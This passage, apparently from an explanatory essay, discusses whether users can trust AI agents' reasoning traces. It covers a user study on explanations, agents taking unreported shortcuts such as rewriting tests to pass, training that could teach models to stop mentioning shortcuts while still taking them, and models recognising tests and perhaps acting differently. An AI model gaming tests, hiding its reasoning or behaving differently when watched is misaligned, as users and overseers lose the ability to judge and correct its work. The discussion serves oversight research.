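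Two-sided arguments still look promising, because people who read them accepted the fewest wrong answers and accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point gap between the two-sided group and the group without explanations is about one standard error, a difference that chance often produces.

The participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written that argument afterwards. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they became more suspicious and judged 67% correctly.

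The participants were judging answers to exam questions, but an agent's user can often check the result directly, for example by looking in the shopping cart. Her situation is like theirs when she can't or doesn't check.

### Shortcuts that the reasoning leaves out

A user who reads every line of the trace can still judge only what it contains. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. The reasoning could therefore leave out a shortcut, a way of appearing to complete a task without doing what the user wanted. For instance, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests.

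Training could make such omissions more common. If a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to mentioning them in its reasoning, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone who relied on the reasoning to judge the training would then overestimate how well the training was working.

How much a clean trace should reassure a user depends on how often the model mentions its shortcuts. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent took one, and the trace doesn't mention any. If the model mentions 90% of its shortcuts, the chance falls to

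(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2%.

The chance falls only to 11% if the model mentions half of them, and to 18% if it mentions one in ten. These figures are illustrative, and a user normally doesn't know which is closest to the truth.

She can partly avoid the problem by relying less on the reasoning and more on the tool calls, the results and the finished work. If the agent rewrote the tests, the log should include a tool call that changed the test file. But a long log may contain hundreds of tool calls, and the reasoning won't show which one matters.

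### When the agent may recognise a test

A careful user might test an agent on a few harmless tasks before trusting it with her email. Many successful trials would normally rule out a common fault, but only if the agent behaves the same way in trials as in ordinary use.

Unlike a game agent, which has no concept of a test, a language model was trained on text about AI testing and can write about it in its reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Models often consider while they work that someone may be testing them.

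A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, but a user can't tell from trial runs alone, because she would need to see what the agent does when it takes the situation to be real. Comparing its trial runs with traces from ordinary use would help. She could also make the trials more realistic by using her own accounts and her usual kinds of request, although mistakes would then have real consequences. A simulated phone full of invented contacts, like the one in ARE, is safer but may be easier to recognise as a test.

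She also can't rely on the trace to determine whether the agent recognised the test, because reasoning text can omit the agent's suspicion that it was being tested, just as it can omit a shortcut the agent took.
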